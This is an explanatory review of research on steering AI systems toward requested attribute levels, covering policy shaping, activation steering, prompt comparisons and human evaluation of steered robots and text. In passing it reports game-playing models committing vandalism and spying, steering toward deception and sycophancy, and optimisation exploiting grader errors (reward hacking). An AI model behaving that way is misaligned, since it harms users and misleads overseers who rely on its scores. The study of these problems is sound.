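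The language-model agents in the table provide little evidence of how effective written instructions are. Both used the outdated Llama 2 7B and scored barely more points than random choice. Telling the model to be kind, honest and humble lowered its violations from 103.6 to 97.0, but an agent that plays this badly has few opportunities to gain points through violations.

The post also tests the Claude models that were current in June 2026. On many measures they did no better than random choice, and Opus did significantly worse on vandalism, as did Sonnet on spying. Each model played each game at most once, and Opus played only 24 of the 30 games. Capable models evidently still commit violations in these games, but the post includes no shaped agents for comparison.

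### A target vector for cyber defence

Members of the same group gave policy shaping an explicit target in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026). Their agents defend a simulated computer network by removing malware, restoring machines and setting up decoys. The attributes are the confidentiality, integrity and availability of particular servers. A formula calculates how much each action contributes to each attribute, without human ratings.

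If z<sub>i</sub>(a) is the contribution of action a to attribute i, and τ<sub>i</sub> is the target, the distance between them is

d(a) = √( Σ<sub>i</sub> (z<sub>i</sub>(a) − τ<sub>i</sub>)² )

A softmax over the negative distances gives the closest actions the highest probabilities, and the method mixes these with the trained agent's own probabilities as before. In principle, a user could ask for a moderate contribution to availability, but the target in the experiments was always the highest attainable score, so they don't test whether the agent can hold an intermediate value.

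The team deliberately left the protected servers out of the agent's reward, so protecting them always competed with its original task. The table shows results for confidentiality on a network of 16 machines. Reward is at most 0, and lower damage is better.

| Agent | Aligned actions | Reward | Damage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained for reward only | 0% | −588 | 0.61 |
| Policy shaping, α = 0.5 | 53% | −991 | 0.29 |
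| Policy shaping, α = 1 | 100% | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Trained with an alignment bonus | 90% | −723 | 0.27 |
| Watches without acting | 0% | −3,199 | 0.61 |

The share of aligned actions is a poor measure of success because the same formula both picks the actions and counts them as aligned. Damage and reward are more informative, and by those measures training with a bonus again did better than shaping on this small network. Full shaping earned less reward than an agent that did nothing.

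On larger networks, the bonus did little. With 46 machines, an agent trained to protect availability chose aligned actions only 6% of the time, perhaps because the bonus became too rare for it to learn from. The bonus reduced damage only from 0.59 to 0.48, whereas shaping at α = 0.5 reduced it to 0.14. But shaping also lowered the reward to −11,627, well below the −8,343 of the agent that only watched, which an operator would accept only if protecting those servers mattered a great deal.

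A simple rule for setting α reduced the loss of reward in some conditions. Mujtaba and colleagues set α to 1 when an attacker had hit a protected server and to 0 otherwise. Against an attacker who ignored the protected servers, the agent using this rule earned −731, almost the same as the original agent's −729, while constant shaping at α = 0.5 earned −804. Against an attacker who targeted them, the rule did only slightly better than constant shaping, partly because it reacts after the damage has begun.

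### Pushing a model's internal signals

A language model doesn't choose from a short list of labelled actions. It chooses one word after another from a vocabulary of many thousands, and a single word rarely shows whether an answer will be humorous or sycophantic. Activation steering therefore works inside the network. At each layer, the model represents each word of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers run the model on examples that have a property and on examples that lack it, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the averages:

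v = (average activations with the property) − (average activations without it)

While the model writes, a program adds a multiple of this difference to the activations h at the same layer:

h′ = h + c × v

Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (0.9, 0.4) for humorous answers and (0.3, 0.6) for serious ones. The difference v is (0.6, −0.2). Adding v with a multiplier c of 2 changes activations of (0.5, 0.5) to (1.7, 0.1). The later layers process the new values as usual, and if the method works, the text is funnier. A negative multiplier should make it more serious.

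Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied this to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they combined five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it with 20 questions, which gave 200 examples. They tried multipliers from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. As the multiplier rose, the trait grew stronger up to a low or moderate value and then weakened. Relevance and coherence fell throughout the range and approached zero at high values.

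A user can turn the multiplier up or down, but it sets the size of a push rather than a target level for a trait such as humor. The level the text reaches also depends on the model, the trait and the question.

The strength of steering can be only loosely connected to its effect. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), increasing one method's scaling factor changed the model's internal signals almost all at once, like an on/off switch, while increasing the number of steered layers changed them gradually. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, studied language models that write by removing noise from a whole passage at once, much as AlignDiff plans a movement. Steering topic and sentiment with equal strength moved topic too far and sentiment not far enough, so their method sets a separate strength for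 each attribute when it steers several together.

The timing of a push also matters. In one of those models, the internal signals for topic were half formed after 2% of the process, and those for sentiment after 23%. A constant push keeps disturbing the text after its topic has settled. Zhou and colleagues concentrated each push in the period when its attribute was forming, which harmed the text's quality less for the same degree of control.

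### Turning a push into a target

In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how steering strength affects the expression of a trait. They ran three steered models on a set of calibration questions at a range of strengths. GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait, from 0 to 100, and a program fitted a rising curve to the average scores. The program then uses the curve to find the strength for a requested score. If a strength of 1.0 produces an average score of 30 and 1.5 produces 70, the program selects 1.25 for a requested score of 50.

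They then tested the selected strengths on new questions. In Qwen3-8B, target scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, produced average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across seven traits, the average steering error was between 4.7 and 6.2 points, depending on the model.

Those errors exclude requests that fell outside the measured curve. Of 28 requests per model, the curves covered 22 for Llama, 20 for Qwen and only 14 for Gemma, which had the lowest error. The targets are also averages over ten questions with ten answers each, so when a user requests a humour score of 60, a single answer may score well above or below that.

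The same study shows why a steering strength means little without calibration. After further training of the steering component for Qwen, a request for 60 needed a strength of 1.22 for an "evil" persona, 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for hallucination. Sycophancy had needed 1.49 before that training, so the curve has to be measured again after every update. Jin and colleagues leave the language model unchanged, but they do train a separate network, on 1,250 examples per model, to calculate the push from a description of the trait.

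*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) calibrates steering strength using simulated players' choices in economic games, including one about lotteries. A search finds the strength that makes a player change its choice at a specified number of tokens. A program can read that number directly from the player's choices, so no judge is needed, whereas a sycophancy score depends on another model's opinion.

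### Would a written instruction do as well?

The most obvious alternative to these methods is to ask for the behaviour in the prompt. Bas and Novak compared the two approaches on the same Llama model. The table gives the average strength of the requested behaviour, out of 100, for four of their five categories.

| Behaviour | Activation steering | Written instruction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
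| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did slightly better than instructions for general tendencies and much worse where the model had to draw on specific knowledge. Steering a model towards "Marie Curie" doesn't supply the facts of her life, whereas putting her name in a prompt helps the model retrieve them. Average relevance also fell to 44 with steering, compared with about 80 for instructions. That average covers all the trials, so settings too strong to be usable probably lowered it.

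In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Rewards-in-Context) published a broader comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* It introduced a test suite called SteerScope, which covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. Its 15 metrics measure how strongly a concept appears in the text, what else changes, and how far the method depends on its training data and the language of the prompt. The less resource-intensive tests used 500 concepts, and the others used 50.

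Eleven of the metrics track side effects, including loss of fluency and relevance, lower scores in mathematics and general knowledge, social bias, and readiness to answer harmful requests. SteerScope puts these metrics on a common scale and averages them, so a composite of 0.10 means that they worsened by ten percentage points on average. It tests each adjustable method at many strengths, because a method that does very little can look harmless.

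On both models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the best prompting method without causing greater side effects. This result depends little on weighting the metrics equally. Yang's team recalculated the composite score with a million random sets of weights, and prompting kept its position in more than 99.8% of them. When a few metrics carried most of the weight, prompting kept its position in 89% of cases for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

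One of SteerScope's smaller tests shows the trade-off in more detail. It used English prompts and 50 concepts with the 2-billion-parameter model. All three measures run from 0 to 2, and the table shows how each changed from the unsteered model.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt tailored to the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
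| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR learns pushes that imitate the effect of a prompt, and adjusts their strength from word to word. Jin and colleagues built their steering network on FLAS. With both methods, the model expressed the concept more strongly than with the tailored prompt but drifted further from the user's question. The simple mean difference was worse than the tailored prompt on every measure. Much of the popular appeal of activation steering comes from that simple version, but SteerScope gives little reason to prefer it to a well-written instruction.

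The wording of the instruction also mattered. Tailored prompts written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, did clearly better than the fixed sentence. A user who types the first phrase that comes to mind may therefore get less from prompting than the headline result implies.

GPT-4o-mini, another language model, judged how well each answer expressed its concept on a three-level scale. An earlier study that used the same judge and scale found a correlation of 0.58 between the judge and five human raters. The correlation among the raters was about the same, at 0.57, so the judge was no worse than another person, but the scores are noisy. Three levels are also too few to test fine control. SteerScope measures whether a concept is absent, faint or clear, so a model could do well on it without distinguishing a humour target of 5 from one of 6.

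Both Gemma models are small and date from 2024. Newer and larger models follow instructions better, which would favour prompting. They may also tolerate internal steering better, and SteerScope can't show which effect is larger.

Defenders of activation steering have a good reply, which Yang and colleagues accept in part. The result shows that stronger effects come with a greater loss of relevance, but a user may accept that loss. Once a model has followed a prompt as far as it will, the prompt's effect can't be increased. A-PSR's gain of 1.31 is larger than either prompt achieved. Researchers who deliberately produce sycophantic text to study it may need that extra strength and care little about lost relevance. The weak effect of written numbers in *From Words to Widgets* also suggests that prompts give limited control over strength.

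The argument is weaker for the household assistant that should be brief and a little funny. Its owner wants a moderate effect and an answer to the question, and prompts did best in that case. Prompts also don't require access to the model's activations, which companies that offer models only through an app or a web service generally don't provide.

Many other agents can't be prompted. The game-playing agents in MACHIAVELLI and the network defenders have no input through which anyone could ask them to be honest or to protect a database. The alternative to policy shaping for these agents is retraining, and shaping is attractive when priorities change often or when training fails, as it did on the larger networks. But shaping needs a list of actions to score. The text games supply one, and the simulated defenders choose among 178 actions on the smallest network and 673 on the largest. A robot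 arm that can move its joints by any amount has no such list, so it would first have to generate candidate movements, as AlignDiff does with its plans.

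## Does a target mean to people what its name says?

A low steering error doesn't tell the owner of the household robot whether a request for a softer walk produces a walk that people would call softer. An experiment can hold a scale to any of four standards:

1. People can tell the levels apart. A walk at a softness of 0.9 is noticeably different from one at 0.1.
2. People put the levels in the right order, so they call the walk at 0.9 the softer one.
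3. Equal steps look equal. Moving from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the walk about as much as moving from 0.5 to 0.9.
4. The result matches what this particular user meant.

A scale can rank behaviours perfectly but still have useless spacing, for instance if all the visible change happens between 0.8 and 0.9. Even when the spacing is good, an owner who wants quiet footsteps can be disappointed if the people who labelled the clips judged softness by how gentle the legs looked.

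### Sorting walks by eye

Dong and colleagues tested whether people could recognise and order AlignDiff's attribute levels. For each question, they set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, recorded five seconds of movement at each setting, and shuffled the three videos. Evaluators read an explanation of the attribute and then matched each video to one of the three levels. The team collected 2,160 questionnaires from 424 people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the four methods that were also evaluated in the automatic test.

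| Training labels and robot | Behaviour cloning | Sequence modelling | TD learning | AlignDiff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scripted, hopper | 1 | 81 | 36 | 85 |
| Scripted, walker | 6 | 10 | 49 | 70 |
| Scripted, humanoid | 20 | 20 | 4 | 66 |
| Human, hopper | 0 | 33 | 16 | 95 |
| Human, walker | 5 | 3 | 59 | 94 |
| Human, humanoid | 22 | 28 | 0 | 66 |

People sorted AlignDiff's videos correctly 85.0% of the time when it had trained on human labels and 73.9% when it had trained on scripted labels, averaged over the three robots. The hopper and the walker account for the whole difference.

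Many of the other results are strangely low. Three videos can be arranged in six ways, so random guessing would get the order right 17% of the time, yet half of the other methods' 18 results are below that. Dong and colleagues give no formula for accuracy, but counting correctly matched videos instead of complete orders wouldn't explain the low scores, because guessing would then score 33%. The scores are probably low because evaluators could mark any or all of the videos "None" if they couldn't determine the level. If "None" counts as an error, and evaluators gave up on half the questions and guessed the rest, accuracy would be about 8%. A robot that reliably did the opposite of every request would also score close to 0, but videos with no visible difference seem a more plausible cause.

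AlignDiff's own results are far above chance under any of these definitions, which is good evidence that people can distinguish and order widely separated levels. But the evaluators had written explanations of the attributes. For torso height, for example, they read that a smaller angle between the legs generally means a higher torso. Their answers therefore show agreement with a written definition, and people given only the attribute's name might sort the videos differently.

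People can rank levels of humanness correctly even when a level doesn't look the way a user would expect. With human labels, people sorted the walker's three levels correctly 93% of the time and the humanoid's 73% of the time. In the team's sample clips, the walker runs much like a person at 0.9. At 0.5 it relies on one leg, like someone with an injury, and at 0.1 it shuffles along in tiny steps. The humanoid collapses and convulses at 0.1. With this dataset, a user who requests 0.5 for the walker, hoping for a slightly mechanical walk, will get a limp.

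### Why the automatic scores point the other way

People found AlignDiff's levels easier to sort when it was trained on human labels rather than scripted ones, but its automatic score was lower, at 0.465 compared with 0.525. Dong and colleagues suggest that scripted labels scored higher because they contain no noise. The two scores are hard to compare, though, because each set of labels trained its own attribute model, which was then apparently used to score the agents trained on those labels. Each model's scores were also rescaled using the lowest and highest in its own data.

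Suppose a robot's walk misses the target by one raw point on both models' scales. If one model's scores span ten points and the other's span five, the same miss counts as 0.1 for the first model and 0.2 for the second. The two averages are then effectively in different units, so comparing them is a poor way to tell which robot followed its instructions better.

The two tests also measure different things. If one robot answers requests for 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with 0, 0.5 and 1, and another answers with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their average errors are identical, but the first robot's videos are easier to sort because its levels are further apart.

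Human labels may also produce a scale with more levels that people can tell apart. A script that compares exact heights ranks one above the other even when they differ by a millimetre, so differences that nobody sees can take up part of its scale. Crowd workers call such pairs equal, which brings the scores closer together and leaves more of the scale for differences they can see. Dong and colleagues similarly argue that human labels lead to more distinct behaviours, even for attributes as measurable as speed. No experiment has separated this explanation from the others.

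### Circular evaluation

AlignDiff uses the same attribute model to label the training data, choose among the robot's plans and grade the result. Because this evaluation is circular, it can reveal that an agent fails to follow the model's scale, but not whether that scale measures the attribute.

If people's judgments could be placed on the same scale as the model's, the two kinds of failure would be related by

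|target − people's judgment| ≤ |target − model's score| + |model's score − people's judgment|

The steering error is the first term on the right. Suppose the target for softness is 0.8, and the robot walks slowly but stamps its feet. A model that has learned to score slowness instead of softness gives the walk 0.78, while people would give it 0.4. The reported error is only 0.02, although the owner cares about the gap between the target and people's score, which is 0.40. More training can remove the reported error without reducing that gap.

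Optimisation can make the hidden error worse. Say the robot has two plans that people would rate 0.75 and 0.5. If the model scores them at 0.70 and 0.79, the robot picks the second plan because the model overrates it. The more plans the robot generates, the more chances it has to find such a mistake. Language models can exploit these mistakes too, as Rewards-in-Context apparently did.

A different automatic grader removes some of the circularity, but it may share the first one's mistakes, especially if both learned from similar data. Human raters are a better check if they don't know what they are supposed to see. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), the researchers themselves compared pairs of texts from different steering methods. Their judgments supported the automatic ones, but people who have worked on making a model sound fearful are likely to notice fear that an ordinary reader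 would miss.

### Toxicity and humour in SteerLM

The SteerLM team tested toxicity with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier that had played no part in the training, so that the evaluation would not be circular. They took the opening turns of 100 conversations with the worst ranking from a collection in which people had tried to provoke a language model into harmful answers. SteerLM answered each opening with its toxicity target set to 0, 3, 6 and 9.

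| Toxicity target | Average toxicity score | Change from the previous level |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.063 | |
| 3 | 0.086 | 0.023 |
| 6 | 0.096 | 0.010 |
| 9 | 0.104 | 0.008 |

Measured toxicity rises with the target, but each step adds less than the one before, and the first accounts for more than half of the total increase. That total is only 0.041 on a classifier scale from 0 to 1. ChatGPT-3.5, which had no toxicity setting, scored 0.066, so a target of 0 produced about as much toxicity as an ordinary assistant, and the maximum target added little. The game writer who needs a convincing villain might not notice the difference between targets of 6 and 9.

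The averages don't show how individual answers changed. A rise of about 0.041 could mean that every answer became slightly ruder, or that four or five went from harmless to vicious while the rest stayed the same. A user would experience these as two different controls. The steps are also uneven on the classifier's scale, but nobody asked readers whether they find them uneven. The result is evidence that the averages are in the right order, according to an independent program.

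The evidence on humour consists of two prompts. When asked for a joke, SteerLM told one with humour set to 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. Dong and colleagues suggest that this could suit a chatbot that has to stay formal. But the setting turns jokes on or off instead of adjusting how strong they are, and a user who sets humour to 6 and asks for a joke presumably wants a mild one.

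The levels were more gradual for the other prompt, which asked for a good way to spend a day. Settings from 0 to 3 gave a long list of activities. At 6, the model added a cheeky reminder to brush your teeth and go to bed on time. At 9, the answer included the line "By spending it with you, of course!" Most people would probably order these answers correctly, but a target of 6 produced a little humour for this prompt and none for the first.

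### How strong a steered emotion looks to readers

More recently, researchers have asked readers to judge the strength of a trait directly. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) used activation steering to push a version of Llama 3 towards six emotions at eight equally spaced strengths. After excluding 37 participants, they analysed ratings from 190 people, ten for each of 19 prompts. Each person rated 48 texts for all six emotions on a scale from 0 to 7. The table gives the average rating for the emotion the team was trying to strengthen.

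| Steering strength | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.57 | 1.35 |
| 0.05 | 1.11 | 0.78 | 1.35 | 3.46 | 1.34 |
| 0.10 | 1.97 | 1.32 | 2.29 | 3.57 | 1.96 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 | 1.98 | 2.17 | 3.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.20 | 2.34 | 3.21 | 2.53 | 4.11 | 2.92 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 4.54 | 4.03 | 4.28 | 3.23 |
| 0.30 | 3.36 | 4.60 | 4.50 | 4.63 | 3.68 |
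| 0.35 | 3.10 | 4.86 | 4.80 | 3.83 | 3.54 |

For these five emotions, readers could tell weak steering from strong and mostly ordered the levels correctly. The small dips in the ratings may be noise, but joy's drop of 0.80 at the highest strength probably isn't. Surprise didn't meet even the easiest standard, since its rating started at 1.47 and ended at 1.18.

Equal increases in strength did not raise readers' ratings equally. For disgust, the step from 0.20 to 0.25 raised the rating by 1.33, while the next step raised it by only 0.06. At the highest strength, readers also found the disgusted texts hard to understand, rating their comprehensibility 2.77 out of 7.

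Uneven spacing can be corrected if someone has measured it. Jin and colleagues based their calibration curves on a language model's scores, but the same procedure works with human ratings. To reach a perceived disgust of 4, it would select a strength of about 0.23. Calibration can't correct the surprise target, because no strength in the tested range increased perceived surprise.

Diallo and colleagues also scored the texts with an emotion classifier. Across the eight strengths, its average scores closely followed the readers' averages for disgust, fear and sadness, with correlations of at least 0.97. For anger, readers' ratings more than tripled, while the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2 and its disgust score rose much more. Readers saw both emotions in the angry texts, rating them 2.95 for anger and 2.57 for disgust at a strength of 0.25. A developer who relied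 on the classifier would have concluded that steering towards anger hardly worked.

The classifier's scores also did not indicate the absolute amount of an attribute that readers saw. Readers saw a fair amount of joy in the unsteered texts, although the classifier's joy score for them was close to zero.

Steering can look more orderly than this in studies without human readers. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that three personality traits rose steadily with steering strength, and describes the sliders as precise, continuous controls. A language model scored the text, and the analysis excluded any setting that made the text much less fluent. Bas and Novak included the high settings and found that traits tended to weaken there. Both results can hold if traits rise steadily only within a moderate range of steering strengths. A slider's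 designer would then need to find where that range ends for each trait.

A high rating for an attribute's strength still doesn't show whether steering changed the style or the content. Diallo and colleagues compare style to a filter that changes the phrasing and leaves the facts alone. One of their prompts asked for a typical day in a 1980s family, and the unsteered model described spaghetti, television and board games. With moderate steering towards anger, it described parents who couldn't afford new clothes or a washing machine, in fairly plain prose. Readers asked how much anger the text conveys could reasonably rate it highly, even though it wouldn't give a user who wanted the same day told in an angrier voice what they asked for.

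### Whose meaning does the scale have?

Two robot owners can disagree about the softness of a walk in two ways. They may want different amounts of it, and then each can set a different target. Or they may disagree about which of two walks is softer, perhaps because one listens to the footsteps and the other watches the knees. A shared scale can't represent both views, whatever targets the owners choose.

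The Bradley–Terry model hides the second kind of disagreement. Suppose 60 people in 100 call walk A softer because it is quieter, and 40 call walk B softer because it looks gentler. The best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. Two nearly identical walks would get the same gap if most people were guessing. The attribute model therefore learns to score A and B as about equally soft, although nobody in the group thinks they are.

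People agree more about some attributes than others. For AlignDiff, three of the original crowd workers labeled the same 100 pairs of walker clips. When answers of "equal" are excluded, all three gave the same answer 99% of the time for speed, 91% for torso height and 86% for humanness, the lowest of the five attributes. Humanness was also harder for the attribute model to learn. When Dong and colleagues cut the training labels from 3,200 to 800, the model's accuracy on held-out humanness labels fell from 88% to 79%, while its accuracy on the other attributes hardly changed.

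The 86% agreement is quite high, but it comes from only three people, who had all worked from the same definitions. Readers of emotional text agreed much less. For the five emotions that steering could strengthen, Diallo and colleagues measured a single-rater reliability of 0.24 to 0.43, where 1 would mean that all the variation in ratings came from differences between the texts. The average of ten raters was much more reliable, at 0.71 to 0.87, and the paper's abstract reports only these higher figures. They are appropriate for judging whether steering works on average. But a user reads an answer alone, so the single-rater figures better indicate whether an answer meant to be "moderately sad" will seem so to that user.

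The true disagreement may be even larger, because the screening test excluded some people who read emotion differently. To pass, participants had to pick the dominant emotion in at least three of five passages. As with the filtering of HelpSteer2's ratings, the remaining judgments are more consistent but represent fewer points of view.

There is little evidence about the effect of culture. In the study by Diallo and colleagues, all participants spoke English as their first language, and 62% identified with Western or European culture and 28% with African culture. The researchers mention culture as one possible reason for the differences between raters, but they didn't compare the groups. The AlignDiff team compared men with women, and people with and without experience of AI, and found no significant difference in sorting accuracy. This is reassuring about the questionnaire, but all the evaluators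 were applying a definition they had just read, which would hide any differences in what the word meant to them beforehand.

Context changes what people ask for. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight five-position personality sliders. Participants could adjust the sliders while they talked to it about stress at work, a nightmare, and leading a difficult team. They consistently wanted some engagement, serviceability and decency, but their other settings varied with the kind of support they were looking for. Some left the personality steady, while others kept changing it.

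These results show how much of each attribute people wanted. They don't show whether a vibrancy of 4 seemed equally vibrant in a conversation about deadlines and in one about a nightmare. The researchers fixed the meaning of each number in advance by writing a description of the behaviour for every position of every slider and putting the relevant ones into the chatbot's instructions. Attribute models trained on general data have to assume that the same value seems equally strong in different conversations.

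### Reaching a result the user has in mind

Researchers need to know what a user meant to test whether the result matches it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, solved this by giving people a goal. They generated an image or text with a model, showed it to a participant, and asked the participant to make the same model reproduce it. Since the model had just produced that output, a failure couldn't be due to the model being unable to produce it.

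Vafa and colleagues divide a user's disappointment into two parts:

best imaginable result − result obtained = (best imaginable − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − result obtained)

Suppose the best imaginable image is worth 10 to a user, the best image the model can produce is worth 9, and the image the user ends up with is worth 5. The model's limits account for 1 point of the loss, and the difficulty of steering accounts for the other 4. Ordinary benchmarks of output quality measure only the loss from the model's limits.

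People found it hard to steer image models. Using ten models, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 goals, with five attempts each. Other people judged the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. A language model that rewrote the first prompt without seeing the goal improved about half as much as people did, which suggests that much of people's progress came from just trying again.

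Bad descriptions were only part of the problem. For 54% of first attempts, judges thought the participant's prompt described the goal better than it described the image the model made from it.

A smaller test with five language models used 118 rewritten news headlines. Raters were very satisfied with the reproductions only 17% of the time, and the last attempt beat the first about as often as chance would predict. Participants couldn't use words that appeared only in the goal headline, which kept them from dictating it but made the task harder than ordinary use. The models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

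All of these participants steered with written prompts, so the study is evidence of a problem that attribute targets might solve, but it doesn't test whether they do. A researcher could test them with the same procedure by picking a hidden target vector, showing people the robot's walk, and asking them to reproduce it with the sliders. Independent judges would then compare the two walks. This would show whether people can translate what they see into values on the scale, which sorting three videos doesn't require.

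Goals supplied by a researcher are clearer than those most people set for themselves. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) had 16 people revise texts with style sliders and, separately, with written prompts. Before each task, participants wrote down what they wanted to change. Unusually, the sliders were named last. The program generated 30 drafts for a prompt, found up to three directions in which the model's internal signals varied most, and then had a second language model give each direction a label, such as "Formality" or "Vividness".

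Participants rated the accuracy of the labels at a median of 5 out of 7, and gave the same median rating to whether the text changed as they expected. Their median rating for being able to get the text to match what they had in mind was 6 with sliders and 5 with prompts, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable with 16 people. Fourteen of the 16 said sliders saved effort.

Participants' goals also changed as they used the sliders. One wanted a message to have "more seriousness" and recognised "Formality" as the word for it. Another wanted a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, and liked a slider called "Dissonance", which they said they wouldn't have known how to describe. All but one participant indicated that they wouldn't have thought of these changes if they had been writing a prompt. Mallavarapu and Gu count this as an advantage of the sliders, and it is one for exploring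 a draft. But a high rating for the final match may partly reflect a goal that the user adopted after seeing the options. Asked which interface they would use for their own writing, eight participants chose the sliders and eight chose prompts. Some of those who preferred prompts valued the freedom to explain exactly what they wanted.

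## Why does changing one attribute change others?

A robot can walk as softly as its owner asked and still disappoint the owner if it now takes twice as long to cross the room. Hwang and colleagues saw this kind of side effect when raising the safety weight made their simulated robot explore less. The steering error alone doesn't show whether the robot changed in a way nobody requested or isn't walking softly enough.

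### Splitting the steering error

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, treat each request to rewrite a text as a movement from one point to another. The source text has attribute values s, the user requests values t, and the rewritten text has values r. They then calculate three numbers:

- Steering error is the distance between t and r.
- Miscalibration is the part of that error that lies along the line from s to t, divided by the distance from s to t. It measures moving too little or too far.
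- Orthogonality is the part at right angles to that line, divided by the distance from s to r. It measures how much of the actual movement the user didn't request.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality. The user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 and the same formality, and the model returns a text that scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.7 for formality. Difficulty is 0.1 too low and formality is 0.3 too high, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The text moved by 0.3 on both attributes, a total distance of 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

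In the example, half of the change was unrequested, but the orthogonality score is 0.71 rather than 0.5 because distances at right angles combine by Pythagoras' theorem. Orthogonality also ignores the size of the movement, so a text that moved by only 0.01 on both attributes would score 0.71 too. A model that returns the source unchanged gets a perfect 0 for orthogonality and a miscalibration of 1.

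### Two thousand rewriting requests

Chang and colleagues tested language models on reading difficulty, formality, lexical diversity and length, all measured by formulas rather than human ratings. Reading difficulty is a US school grade calculated from sentence length and syllables per word. The formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. Lexical diversity measures how far a text runs before its words become repetitive, and length is a word count. Each scale runs from 0 to 1 and covers the middle 95% of a collection of 8,303 texts. For reading difficulty, 0 means grade 2.8 and 1 means grade 12.9.

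The team took 64 texts from news stories, novels, Reddit posts and summaries of television episodes, and wrote 32 requests for each, 2,048 in all. Each request changed three attributes, in words such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer", and left the fourth alone. In the main comparison, the team also told the models not to change anything else, even if the result sounded unnatural.

Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing attribute levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, so a typical rewrite moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but orthogonality stayed high in every model family. In Llama 3.1, miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

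Requests that went against the usual pattern were harder to meet. Llama-3.3-70B had a steering error of 0.404 when the user wanted reading difficulty and formality to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions, as in a text that is harder to read but less formal. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the comparison also had higher errors when the two were meant to move in opposite directions.

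The formulas make these results easy to reproduce, but a reader might not notice every change they detect. When a small language model compared the originals with the rewrites, its judgments matched the formulas 84% of the time on length, about 73% on difficulty and formality, and 67% on lexical diversity.

### Newer models

All the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Later tests use different measures, but unrequested changes still turn up.

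*A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 style words on GPT-5-mini and two smaller open models. One of the smaller models, Qwen3-8B, also judged each styled answer against one written without a style instruction, so 50% means no effect. Averaged over the three models, the judge rated answers written to be "concise" as more expert than the plain ones 25.6% of the time, and more helpful 23.2% of the time. GPT-5-mini showed only weak effects in task-oriented conversations, which may be progress or may mean that it responded less to style words in general.

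*Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports how three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, revised 300 personal stories. When asked only for a general improvement, all three significantly changed all 13 measured style markers, and each marker moved in the same direction in every model. The request named no attribute, so we can't tell which changes were unwanted. But the models evidently share a default direction, and a user who wants a different style has to steer against it.

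An audit in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) is closer to Chang and colleagues' test. A model had to change the register of pieces of advice while preserving their verdict, stance and depth. Only 36.5% of the rewrites kept the original persona, such as stoic or gloomy, and the median length grew from 51 words to 116.

### Attributes tied together in the world

Some side effects are unavoidable under any training method because the attributes themselves are connected. A robot's walking speed is its step length multiplied by its steps per second, so taking longer steps at the same rate must make it faster. A 50-word summary has to leave out most of what a 500-word one can include.

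Reading difficulty and formality are more loosely connected. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the user wanted a chatty story made more formal but easier to read. The original model raised the average word length from 1.1 syllables to 1.7 and left the sentences at about 22 words. The longer words alone added 7.1 school grades. After further training, the model used 1.4 syllables per word but cut the sentences from 22.5 words to 12.5. By the formula, the longer words added about 3.5 grades and the shorter sentences removed 3.9. A text can therefore become more formal and slightly easier to read at once, so the original model didn't have to make the story harder to read.

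### Attributes that occur together in the training data

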